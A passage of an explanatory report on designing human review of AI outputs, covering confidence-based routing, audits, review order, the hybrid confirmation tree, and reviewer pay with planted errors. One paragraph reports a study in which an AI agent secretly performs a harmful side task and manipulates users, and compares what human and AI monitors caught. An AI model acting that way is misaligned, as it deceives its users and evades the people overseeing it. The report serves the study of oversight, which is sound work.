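| Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences | 87.7% | 89.3% | 91.3% |

(The last row gives the result when each group decides the 280 sentences and the AI decides the others.)

On the 280 sentences that people decided, people without help got about 30 more right than the AI did, an advantage of 11 percentage points. Because those sentences were only 15% of the 1,918 in the full set, the gain in overall accuracy was 1.6 points.

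The gain also took a lot of time. Each sentence received about 5.5 ratings, and people without help rated about 25 sentences an hour. At that pace, voting on 280 sentences takes about 60 hours, or two hours for every extra right answer. People shown evidence worked more slowly, at about 15 sentences an hour, but corrected so many more that each extra right answer took about an hour and a half. These figures are rough because the rate of 25 an hour comes from the full set, which included easier sentences.

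Both gains may be slightly overstated. The researchers chose 0.62 because accuracy peaked near that value on these same sentences, and a threshold fixed in advance would probably do slightly worse. The people shown evidence took part later, when many had already practised the task. In an even later round, people without help brought the total to 90.3%, so practice may explain part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%.

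Routing worked here for two reasons. First, the AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated, so its low scores marked the sentences it was likely to get wrong. It was right on about 92% of the sentences above the threshold. Second, people's errors were partly on different sentences from the AI's. Their accuracy dropped from about 82% above the threshold to 71.3% below it, a much smaller fall than the AI's. If people had found the same sentences just as hard, the confidence scores would have identified difficult sentences, but none where a person could help.

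### Where it gained almost nothing

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried the same approach on a much wider range of work. They collected 1,886 items from nine sources, including expert science questions, long stories, web searches and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. They used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the AI and crowdworkers as the people. They dropped one source because the AI got nearly everything right, and used part of the remaining data to set the thresholds.

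On the 952 test items, the AI scored 68.9% and a majority vote of people scored 49.9%. The best routing method scored 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or about four items, better than the AI. Three of those four items were web-search questions, the source most like the DeepMind task. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect this small, so the true gain could well be zero.

Even perfect routing could have raised accuracy by at most 8.9 points over the AI alone, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. The reverse was roughly three times as common. A router that can't distinguish the two cases does best by leaving nearly everything to the AI, and in this study at least 93% of items stayed with the AI.

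Xu and colleagues put much of the blame on confidence scores that looked similar for right and wrong answers. This is clearest for the three sources that tested deception, where a right answer was no more likely than a wrong one to have the higher confidence. The scores were more useful in a separate analysis of 191 items, where right answers had the higher confidence about 81% of the time. But the 122 test items where the AI was least confident were also hard for people, who scored 35.2% when voting without help, compared with 37.7% for the AI.

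Better routing might help most with the deception transcripts. In one set, an AI agent sometimes secretly carried out a harmful task alongside its assigned one, and people and the AI reviewer gave different verdicts on 60% of the transcripts. People noticed patterns familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI reviewer noticed small departures from instructions, such as a wrong payment amount. In another set, people caught attempts to manipulate the user socially and the AI reviewer caught suspicious links. An organisation whose records show a difference like this could route cases by type. However, the researchers found these patterns by reading a small number of disagreements afterwards, so the patterns need testing on new cases.

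#### Two suggested answers

For the low-confidence items, the researchers also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. With majority voting the rise was much smaller, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

Most of the improvement came on items the AI already had right, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. Accepting a correct answer from the AI adds nothing to what it would have achieved alone. On items the AI had wrong, people's accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance, and they still adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time.

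### Which cases to automate, delegate and disclose

The two studies above chose thresholds by trying many of them on the data. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) shows how to calculate the threshold from one curve, which gives the chance that a person will decide correctly after seeing each probability an AI might state. The researchers call the curve a sufficient statistic because, under their assumptions, a designer needs no other information about how people behave. The curve already includes the effects of any overconfidence, distrust or laziness.

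The estimate of the curve comes from an experiment in which 1,501 people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. For each statement, they saw the probability that it was true according to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access. Participants could search the web themselves and earned more for accurate answers.

If an AI's probabilities are calibrated and it gives a statement a 90% chance of being true, accepting its verdict is right 90% of the time. At 50%, its verdict is no better than a guess, but people who saw that probability were right 62% of the time. People did better than the AI when its probability was between 0.33 and 0.69, and worse outside that range, even though they could have matched it by copying its verdict. The best policy was therefore to accept the AI's verdict outside the range and send statements inside it to a person, who would also see the AI's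 probability.

The researchers then tested this policy and several others on a new group of people:

| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% |

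(The figure for the AI alone is a calculation from its calibrated probabilities.)

The best policy beat full automation by 1.6 points. Nearly all of that gain came from dividing the cases well. Showing people the AI's probability on the delegated cases added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. A probability near 50% gives a person very little information, so a designer loses little by leaving it off the screen.

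Where a rule requires a person to decide every case, the AI's probability is more useful. It raised accuracy by 3.5 points, but people were still less accurate than the AI alone, mainly because they were overconfident. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would have added 1.7 points, and correcting their distrust of the AI only 0.1. That result comes from amateurs, and an earlier study of radiologists found the reverse.

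#### When the machine improves

Because the curve describes people, the researchers could combine it with a newer AI's probabilities and predict the best policy without another experiment. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and web access, the share of statements worth delegating fell from 45.5% to 13.9%. The predicted gain over full automation fell from 2.3 points to 0.4. (The 2.3 is also a prediction, for a sample of 5,000 statements, which is why it differs from the 1.6 in the experiment.)

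Each extra right answer took about 20 human decisions with the older model and takes about 35 with the newer one. Most of the delegated statements now lie near the edge of the range, where people are hardly better than the AI. The forecast assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's. Errors in the answer key also make it less reliable. When the researchers examined 20 of the newer model's apparent mistakes, they judged the official answer wrong or ambiguous in 12.

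An organisation that keeps its old threshold after upgrading its model may spend much of its reviewers' time on cases where they no longer help. It should recalculate the threshold for each new model and check that k is still low enough to justify any review.

### Errors the machine is confident about

When only low-confidence outputs go to a reviewer, errors the AI makes with high confidence go unchecked. In the DeepMind study, the AI made about 236 errors. About 111 were among the 280 sentences that went to people for a decision. The other 125 or so, more than half, were among the sentences that nobody checked, even though the confidence scores worked well.

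Other tests also found high confidence in wrong answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested leading models from six companies, and in one part of the test their stated confidence was above 80 out of 100 for 120 of 167 wrong answers. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), the share of legal cases that a system got wrong with a stated confidence of at least 9 out of 10 ranged from 6.7% for ChatGPT to 31.7% for Meta AI. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) found that a model labelling texts for empathy had a confidence of at least 0.9 on 78% of them, but was right on only 38% of those.

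*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) measured the confidence of three small open models by asking each financial question eight more times and checking whether the answers agreed. When all eight new answers matched the original, the original was still wrong in 15% to 23% of cases on the main benchmark. Review queues based on the models' outputs, limited to 20% of all answers, caught 7% to 25% of these confident errors, compared with the 20% that random selection would have caught.

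A detector that read the models' internal activity did better, at 26% to 40%. It works only for organisations that run the model themselves, and it lost much of its accuracy when Wang moved it from one set of financial questions to another.

Confidence can still help decide which outputs go to a reviewer. In all 16 comparisons in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), reasoning models chose to abstain more often when their answer was wrong than when it was right, by between 5 and 26 percentage points. But the scores need checking for each model and each task. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to work out an author's age, and their stated confidence predicted which model had answered much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Average confidence ranged from 62 to 88 across the models, so a single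 threshold of 80 would mostly have sorted the outputs by model.

### Auditing a random sample

An organisation that reviews only uncertain outputs will have no record of the errors the machine makes confidently, so it can't tell how many there are. It can find out by having someone carefully check a random sample of the outputs that would otherwise get no review.

How large the sample must be depends on the error rate that the organisation wants to be able to detect. If a share q of the unreviewed outputs is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains no errors is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a simple approximation:

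```
n ≈ 3 / q
```

A sample of this size has a 95% chance of including at least one error. The person checking it may overlook that error, though, so the last column shows the sample needed if they catch only 60%:

| Share of unreviewed outputs that are wrong | Sample needed with a perfect checker | Sample needed with a 60% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

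A sample of about 300 outputs is a reasonable starting point for many organisations. If a careful check finds no errors in the sample, the organisation can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. The total number of outputs hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so 300 works as well for a million outputs as for ten thousand.

Estimating a rate takes more cases than detecting a problem. In the DeepMind study, about 7.7% of the sentences above the confidence threshold had a wrong verdict. A random sample of 300 of them would contain about 23 errors, which is consistent with a true rate from about 5% to 11%. Halving the width of that range would take about four times as many cases.

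The reviewer described at the start of this section can do about 2,400 ordinary reviews in a month of 20 working days. A monthly audit of 300 outputs takes an eighth of that time, or a quarter if each check takes twice as long as an ordinary review. The longer check is usually worth the time, because a reviewer who wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs will report a 5% error rate even when the machine has made no errors. If 300 a month is too many, the organisation can collect the sample over three months, as long as nobody changes the machine in the meantime.

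A sample that is large enough overall can still be too small for the groups that matter. If posts quoting a slur to condemn it make up 2% of all posts, a sample of 300 will include about six. The organisation can take 300 from that group and 300 from the rest, but it then has to weight the results by each group's share of all posts. Suppose 30% of the labels in the small group are wrong and 1% of the rest are. The overall error rate is 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.6%, but pooling the 600 cases without weights would give 15.5%.

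The audit can also correct the routing. If it shows that outputs with a stated confidence of 95% are wrong 20% of the time, the organisation should set p to 20% for those outputs, which would put them above the 15% threshold in the first example. If the errors cluster in one kind of case, the organisation can send all cases of that kind to a reviewer, whatever the machine's confidence. Random selection has to continue after these changes to find the errors that the new routing still misses.

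## Whether the reviewer should judge before seeing the machine's answer

The designer also has to decide when the reviewer sees the machine's answer. Most review steps show it immediately, but a reviewer can instead record their own answer first, or never see the machine's answer.

| | Machine first | Reviewer first | Independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The reviewer sees the case and the machine's answer together | The reviewer sees only the case and records an answer | A person and the machine each answer without seeing the other's answer |
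| Next | The reviewer accepts or rejects the machine's answer | The reviewer sees the machine's answer and keeps or changes their own | If the answers match, that answer stands. If not, a second person decides |
| Human time | One check | One full answer, plus a second look when the two differ | One full answer, plus another person's when the two differ |
| Error it should prevent | Slips the reviewer would make alone | Following a wrong answer the reviewer would have avoided alone | Misjudging when to trust the machine |

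The difference in reviewer time depends on how much longer it takes to solve a case than to check an answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that checking takes two minutes and solving takes five. Machine-first review then takes two minutes per case, and reviewer-first review takes a little over five. Independent answers take nearly seven minutes on average if a third of the cases need a second person. When checking takes the same reasoning as solving, as with many diagnoses, reviewer-first review takes little more time than machine-first review.

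### Anchoring

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to end up closer to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants read an AI summary and some user reviews before rating a product. The summary influenced them more when it came before the reviews than after. The reviews had the same influence whether they came first or second.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, both alone and with an AI's estimate. In a statistical model of their final figures, their own estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. An expert who would have said 40% alone and saw an AI estimate of 60% would finish nearly halfway between the two. The AI's estimate influenced experts whether it was better or worse than their own, and the effect was stronger under time pressure.

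### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing means making people think a case through when they decide, instead of settling for a quick impression. Clinicians use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to do this, and asking a reviewer to answer before seeing the machine's answer is another form of it.

The best-known positive result comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The researchers showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others could see them only after giving an initial answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

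When the AI was wrong, participants who immediately saw its suggestion found the right ingredient only 8% of the time. With the three forcing designs combined, the figure was 27%. People with no AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions.

Over all the meals, participants did about the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since they did better with forcing when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right (roughly 67% compared with 72%). The three designs also didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a simple delay.

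*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (2025) found that physicians who made a diagnosis before seeing an AI's advice were more accurate than those who saw the advice along with the case. Both groups were more accurate than physicians without AI. Those who answered first studied the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect. All the physicians were thinking aloud, though, which may have made them more careful than they are in ordinary work.

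Two other experiments with experts found little difference in accuracy. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who answered before seeing the AI's answers agreed with it slightly less often, whether it was right or wrong. They changed only 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's, although the AI was more accurate than they were. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so answering first took no measurable extra time.

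Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave written cases to 70 physicians. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, not a significant difference. The AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps. Answering first took 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds after the researchers excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions.

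The trial also found that physicians' answers had an anchoring effect on the AI. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI system along with the case. In a sample of these cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. Instructions to disregard the physician's answer didn't fully prevent this, so the software has to withhold that answer until the AI has produced its own.

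### The heart-sound experiment

An experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, casts more doubt on having the reviewer answer first. According to Neely's commentary on the experiment, *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%.

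The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them volunteered that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly. Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's answer did not improve performance. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, the group that judged first scored 52%, while the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 65%.

The table compares the experiments that have figures for both orders:

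| Task | Machine first | Reviewer first |
|---|---|---|
| Meals, AI wrong | 8% | 27% (all forcing designs) |
| Meals, all cases | 56% | 57% (all forcing designs) |
| Dog X-rays, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Dog X-rays, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Written medical cases | 85% | 82% |
| Heart sounds, AI always wrong | 65% | 52% |

(The X-ray figures for a wrong AI cover only findings on which radiologists usually agree.)

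One likely reason for the contrast is that answering first can protect only a correct first answer. On meals the AI got wrong, people working alone did far better than people who saw its suggestions, so there were many correct first answers to protect. In the last heart-sound block, the researchers had deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard and saw, so many first answers may have been wrong before the AI's appeared.

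The number of possible answers may matter too. The meal task offered about ten ingredients, so a person and an AI that were both wrong could easily choose different ones, and the disagreement might prompt the person to reconsider. With only two labels, a person and an AI that are both wrong always agree, and the reviewer may take this as confirmation. None of these experiments tested that explanation.

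Chance may also partly explain the result. If the heart-sound groups were equal in size, each had only 24 physicians. The participants included many trainees (38%). A machine that drops to 0% accuracy is very different from one that is wrong on 5% of cases. The experiment is a good reason not to rely on answering first as protection against a sudden breakdown, but it is weak evidence that answering first does harm in ordinary use.

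### The hybrid confirmation tree

A reviewer who answers first can become anchored on their own answer, as the radiologists' 5% revision rate suggests. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid this on questions with two possible answers, by never asking anyone to reconsider. A person and a machine answer independently. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie.

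Let A be the first person's accuracy, M the machine's and T the tie-breaker's. If their errors are independent:

```
accuracy = A·M + A·(1 − M)·T + (1 − A)·M·T
human judgements per case = 1 + A·(1 − M) + (1 − A)·M
```

Suppose both people are right 75% of the time and the machine 85%:

| First person | Machine | Share of cases | Share that end up right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 63.75% | 63.75% |
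| Right | Wrong | 11.25% | 8.44% |
| Wrong | Right | 21.25% | 15.94% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3.75% | 0% |
| Total | | 100% | 88.1% |

The tree is right 88.1% of the time, about three percentage points more than the machine. It needs the tie-breaker in 32.5% of cases, so it takes an average of 1.325 human judgements per case. A majority vote of three such people would be right only 84.4% of the time and would take an average of 2.375 judgements per case, even if the third person voted only when the other two disagreed.

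With two possible answers, the tree overturns the machine only when both people independently disagree with it. In the earlier formula, the catch rate is then 0.75², or 56%, and the false rejection rate is 0.25², or about 6%. So these two people would lower the accuracy of any machine that is wrong less than 10% of the time.

The tree's accuracy depends heavily on who breaks the tie. Replacing the second person with an expert who is right 90% of the time raises it to 93%, and the expert sees only a third of the cases.

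#### When errors coincide

The example assumes that a case that misleads one person is no more likely to mislead the other or the machine. Real errors tend to cluster on the same hard cases. Berger and colleagues measure this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of answers agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. In their model, the machine and the tie-breaker sometimes copy the first person's answer and otherwise answer independently. Applying it to the example, with the same kappa for both pairs, gives:

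| Kappa | Accuracy of the tree | Human judgements per case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 86.1% | 1.29 |
| 0.2 | 84.2% | 1.26 |
| 0.3 | 82.5% | 1.23 |

The machine alone is right 85% of the time, and the tree does no better than that once kappa reaches about 0.16. At 0.3, the first person and the machine share a wrong answer in 8.6% of cases, up from 3.75%, and nobody looks at those again. The tie-breaker's accuracy on disputed cases also falls to 61%. Fewer cases go to the tie-breaker as errors coincide more, but only because the tree misses more of the errors.

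Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing data sets: two on skin cancer, two on geopolitical forecasts, and one each on deepfake videos and criminal rearrest. They combined stored answers, so nobody worked through the procedure. The tree beat a three-person majority vote in every set, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, with 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But it did worse than the machine alone in all six. The correlations in each data set were high enough for the model to predict this.

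#### Comparison with taking advice

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a second study by the same group, compared the tree with people who saw an AI's advice before deciding. It used ten data sets with over 41,000 human judgements, on subjects such as skin cancer, colonoscopy and fake hotel reviews. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. Its pooled advantage was 4.45 points, but one data set, on rearrest, supplied more than half the cases. Weighting the ten results equally gives an average advantage of about 3.4 points.

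In three of the sets, people answered first and then saw the advice. The tree beat that procedure by 4.6 to 5.8 points, although the skin-cancer result was uncertain enough that there may have been no difference.

The advantage came from how each procedure settled disagreements:

| When the person and the AI disagreed | People who saw the advice | Tie-breaker in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: chose the AI's answer | 34% | 71% |
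| AI wrong: chose the other answer | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer. This protected them when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right 77% of the time. Their behaviour gives a d' of only about 0.43, so they could barely tell good advice from bad when it contradicted them, and they also rejected too much of the advice. If the reviewer in the worked example behaved this way, accuracy would be 80%, below the machine's 85%.

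The tree therefore catches fewer of the machine's errors than advice-taking does, even though it gets more cases right overall. An organisation that wants a reviewer mainly to stop rare, severe errors could be worse off with the tree.

Explaining the AI's advice did not reliably make people as accurate as the tree. The tree was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons with explained advice, about equal in two and worse in three. All three worse results came from the hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time and so made poor tie-breakers.

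The tree took more labor than advice-taking because it needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases. Some of its advantage may come from the extra people, and the study doesn't show what a second person could have added to advice-taking.

#### Breast screening

Breast screening provides a more practical test, because many programmes already have two people read each mammogram and an arbitrator settle disagreements. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) estimated that replacing one of the two readers with AI reduced total reading time by 32.1%, although arbitration reads rose by 60.3%. The totals imply that each arbitration counted as five ordinary reads. At that rate, the worked example would require the equivalent of 2.6 judgements per case instead of 1.325.

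In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 disputed cases from a set of 50,000 women. Replacing the second reader with AI was no worse than using two people, within a margin of five percentage points, and took less work. Arbitrators corrected many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women whose cancers were found only later, between screenings or at the next one. Arbitrators can therefore be poor judges of cases where the AI detects something people can't see.

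### Choosing a procedure

Showing the machine's answer first makes sense when checking is much faster than solving, as when a reviewer compares a copied figure with its source. It also suits outputs such as long summaries, where writing a separate answer would take too long and no two answers would match. If the reviewer is far less accurate than the machine and can't check its answer quickly, neither order is likely to help much.

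Having reviewers answer before they see the machine's answer is worth trying when they are often right on the cases the machine gets wrong, and when following a wrong answer does more harm than ignoring a right one. The reviewer's answer should be short, such as a label or a diagnosis, and reviewers need enough time to reconsider. Solving cases themselves also keeps reviewers in practice.

Having the reviewer answer before seeing the machine's answer works best for questions with a few fixed options, where people and the machine are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. An organisation that already pays two people per case may save money by replacing one of them with a machine, but one that uses a single reviewer will pay more. When the reviewer and the machine disagree, the most skilled people should decide.

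If one kind of error is much worse than the other, the organisation can adjust the machine's threshold. For example, if the machine labels more scans "cancer", more of the first reader's "no cancer" decisions will go to a second person. If it labels every scan "cancer", it takes two people to clear a patient.

An organisation can estimate how the tree would perform before adopting it. Two reviewers judge a few hundred past cases whose correct answers are known, without seeing the machine's answers, and software combines the stored answers as Berger and colleagues did. The same data show how often the reviewers are right when the machine is wrong, which is the upper limit on how many correct answers could be protected by having reviewers answer first.

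## Workload, pay and planted errors

Every procedure described so far depends on the reviewer examining each case. That takes time, which the organisation has to provide, and effort, which it usually can't observe.

### Minutes per case

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit on time as a simple inequality:

```
number of outputs × minutes per review ≤ minutes of reviewer time
```

In the earlier routing example, a machine produced 2,000 outputs a day and a reviewer could check 120 in six hours, at three minutes each. Reviewing everything would take about 17 reviewers. Five reviewers would have only 54 seconds per output.

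That organisation can review 600 outputs properly and let the other 1,400 take effect without review, or it can give all 2,000 a quick look. The first option is usually better because the organisation can choose the 600 where review is most valuable, and its records will show which outputs nobody checked. If reviewers approve all 2,000 after a quick look, the records will look the same as if someone had checked them properly.

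Reviewers who are short of time tend to accept more. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. Promoted examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

In 2023 ProPublica reported a more extreme case at the American health insurer Cigna. It said that Cigna's software picked out claims where the treatment didn't match the insurer's list for the diagnosis, and that company doctors signed off the denials in batches. Over two months the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That adds up to about 100 hours of work, compared with 15,000 hours at three minutes per claim. Cigna disputed the account and said that the system sped up payment for routine screenings. Even if the individual denials were correct, the signatures were not evidence of review, because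 nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds.

Hiring more reviewers may delay a shortage only briefly. In Naito's model, if the review workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the shortage by 2.6 years. The growth rate is an assumption, but many organisations can increase a machine's output far more easily than they can recruit people to check it.

Six hours of review a day may also be optimistic. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for airport security research, describes a study of officers who examine X-ray images of baggage. When the workload was high, the share of threats they detected began to fall after ten minutes, and then fell faster. The European Union limits officers to 20 minutes of this task at a time, although according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, little is known about how performance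 changes over a session. Reading text is a different task, so an organisation should check whether its reviewers catch fewer errors late in a session.

### Why checking a good machine pays badly

Reviewers may not check outputs carefully even when they have enough time. If the machine is wrong on 1% of outputs, a reviewer who accepts everything without looking gets 99% right, while one who works hard enough to catch half the errors gets 99.5% right. The second reviewer does much more work, but a manager would hardly notice the difference in results.

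Paying reviewers per output makes this worse. At 50p per output, a reviewer who spends three minutes on each earns £10 an hour, and one who spends 30 seconds earns £60.

As a machine improves, the pay needed to keep people checking it rises sharply. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School studied this problem in 2025 and called it the human-AI contracting paradox. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Wharton's summary of their research, says that an organisation may rationally respond by delaying a better machine, dropping review and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable machine that keeps people engaged.

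#### A worked example

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalises the result. In its model, the reviewer chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, and more effort raises the catch rate. In the simplest version, the catch rate equals e and the effort costs the reviewer e²/2. In pounds, the effort of catching every error costs the reviewer 50p per output, and catching half costs 12.5p.

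Suppose the organisation pays an amount R for each output that is correct after review. The reviewer's expected gain per output is:

```
R × (1 − p + p·e) − e²/2
```

For each unit of extra effort, the reviewer earns R·p more and bears a cost of e, so they stop where e = R·p. To get a catch rate of 50% (e = 0.5), the organisation must set R at 0.5/p. That is £5 per correct output when the machine is wrong 10% of the time, and £50 when it is wrong 1% of the time. The reviewer's effort is worth 12.5 pence in both cases, and nearly all the money pays for outputs that were correct anyway.

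Checking only a sample of the reviewer's work doesn't help. If the organisation scores and pays for one output in ten, R has to be ten times larger.

#### The two theorems

Yin and colleagues prove that this holds beyond the example. If pay rises linearly with accuracy and reviewers care only about their average pay, then the expected pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p.

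Their second theorem covers every rule that depends only on whether the final outputs are correct, including accuracy targets, random spot checks and rewards for agreeing with other reviewers. Expected pay still grows without limit as the machine's error rate, p, approaches zero, but the lower bound is much weaker. For reviewers who care only about their average pay, the bound is proportional to log(1/p). When p falls from 10% to 0.1%, this bound triples, while the bound for straight-line pay rises a hundredfold.

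The theorems assume that pay can't fall below zero. If the organisation could fine reviewers £50 for each missed error, then at p = 1% they would choose the same 50% catch rate and pay an expected fine of only 25p per output. But few people would accept a job in which one missed error costs them more than they earn from a hundred outputs.

The proof of the second theorem also applies the same pay rule at every value of p. An organisation that knows p can revise the rule each time the machine improves, and pay only for accuracy above the machine's own. At p = 1%, paying £50 times the improvement would again produce a 50% catch rate, for about £0.25 per output. But such a small improvement is hard to measure. Distinguishing a reviewer who halves the errors from one who does nothing, with a 5% chance of a mistake either way, takes roughly 3,000 outputs with known answers at p = 1% and about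 30,000 at p = 0.1%.

Routing also reduces the problem, because it raises the error rate among the outputs a reviewer sees. If a filter could put all the errors from 1,000 outputs at p = 1% into a group of 100, the organisation would need to pay £5 per correct output in that group instead of £50 for each of the 1,000. Real filters miss some errors, but the benefit of routing is one reason Wharton's summary recommends machines with predictable weaknesses.

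### Paying for planted errors

Yin and colleagues' solution is to plant errors. The organisation mixes a small share of deliberately wrong outputs with the real ones and pays the reviewer a bonus for each planted error they correct. The reviewer can't tell which outputs are planted, so they have to check all of them to earn the bonus.

With planted errors on 5% of tasks and a bonus of £10, the reviewer's expected gain is:

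```
0.05 × 10 × e − e²/2
```

The reviewer's best choice of effort is e = 0.5. The machine's error rate doesn't appear in the formula, so the reviewer makes the same effort however good the machine is. The expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5, or 25p per task.

| | Machine error rate 10% | Machine error rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per correct output needed for a 50% catch rate | £5 | £50 |
| Expected accuracy pay per output | £4.75 | £49.75 |
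| Accuracy pay per real error caught | £95 | £9,950 |
| Expected planted-error bonus per task | £0.25 | £0.25 |
| Planted-error bonus per real error caught | £5.30 | £53 |

Planted errors keep the cost per task constant, but the last row shows that each real error caught still costs ten times as much at a 1% error rate as at 10%, because a better machine makes fewer of them. At some point catching them is no longer worth the money, and the organisation should stop reviewing those outputs.

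Ordinary test questions with known answers don't have the same effect as planted errors. If the machine gets its usual 99% of them right, a reviewer who accepts everything also scores 99%, so the planted outputs have to be wrong.

#### Reviewers who reject too much

In the model, a reviewer either corrects an error or misses it, and never rejects a correct output. In practice, if there are two labels and rejecting one selects the other, a reviewer can reject everything, collect every bonus and earn 50p per task without reading anything, while an honest reviewer earns 25p.

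The organisation can prevent this by adding an equal number of outputs it knows are correct and deducting £10 from the reviewer's bonuses for each one they reject. Rejecting everything then earns nothing on average.

Planted errors can also make honest reviewers reject too readily, because they make errors look more common than they are. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* reports a field experiment in which 290 people looked for cancerous cells in images. One image in three was a test image with a known answer. When the researchers raised the share of test images containing cancerous cells from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer of these cells in the real images but raised more false alarms, although the share of real images containing them stayed at 20%. Prizes depended only on the test images, so reporting cancerous cells more readily was also a sensible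 response to the contest.

Planting errors can significantly reduce the accuracy of the real outputs when real errors are rare. At a machine error rate of 2%, the reviewer from the earlier examples can raise accuracy by 0.17 points at best. If the organisation plants errors on 5% of tasks, about 7% of what the reviewer sees is wrong. A reviewer who chooses the best cut-off for that mixture will lower the accuracy of the real outputs by about 0.25 points, unless the bonus also makes them better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones.

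Planting fewer errors and paying a larger bonus for each avoids most of this loss. With planted errors on 1% of tasks and a bonus of £50, effort and expected cost in the model stay the same, and the same reviewer would raise accuracy by about 0.14 points. But someone who reviews 120 outputs a day would see only about one planted error in that time, so their pay would depend more on luck and the organisation would need longer to learn how well they were doing.

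### Making planted errors and keeping them harmless

Yin and colleagues describe two ways to make planted errors. An organisation can alter a correct output, for example by changing a date in a summary. This is easy to do in large numbers, but the error may not resemble the machine's own mistakes. It can also reuse the machine's past errors that someone caught and corrected. These look authentic, but a good machine produces few of them, and a new version may make different mistakes. Because someone noticed these errors, they may also be easier to spot than the ones that still get through.

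Altered outputs have to be wrong enough that a careful reviewer would reject them. If the machine estimates a length as 40.0 cm and the organisation changes it to 40.1 cm, a reviewer may reasonably accept the new figure. Changing it to 400 cm, however, makes the error obvious without checking.

A planted error must never take effect. The software must keep a hidden record of which outputs are planted and discard them whether the reviewer accepts or rejects them. If the organisation created a planted error by altering a live output, the original still needs its own review. The organisation must also exclude planted outputs from the error statistics and any data used to retrain the machine.

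#### If reviewers recognise them

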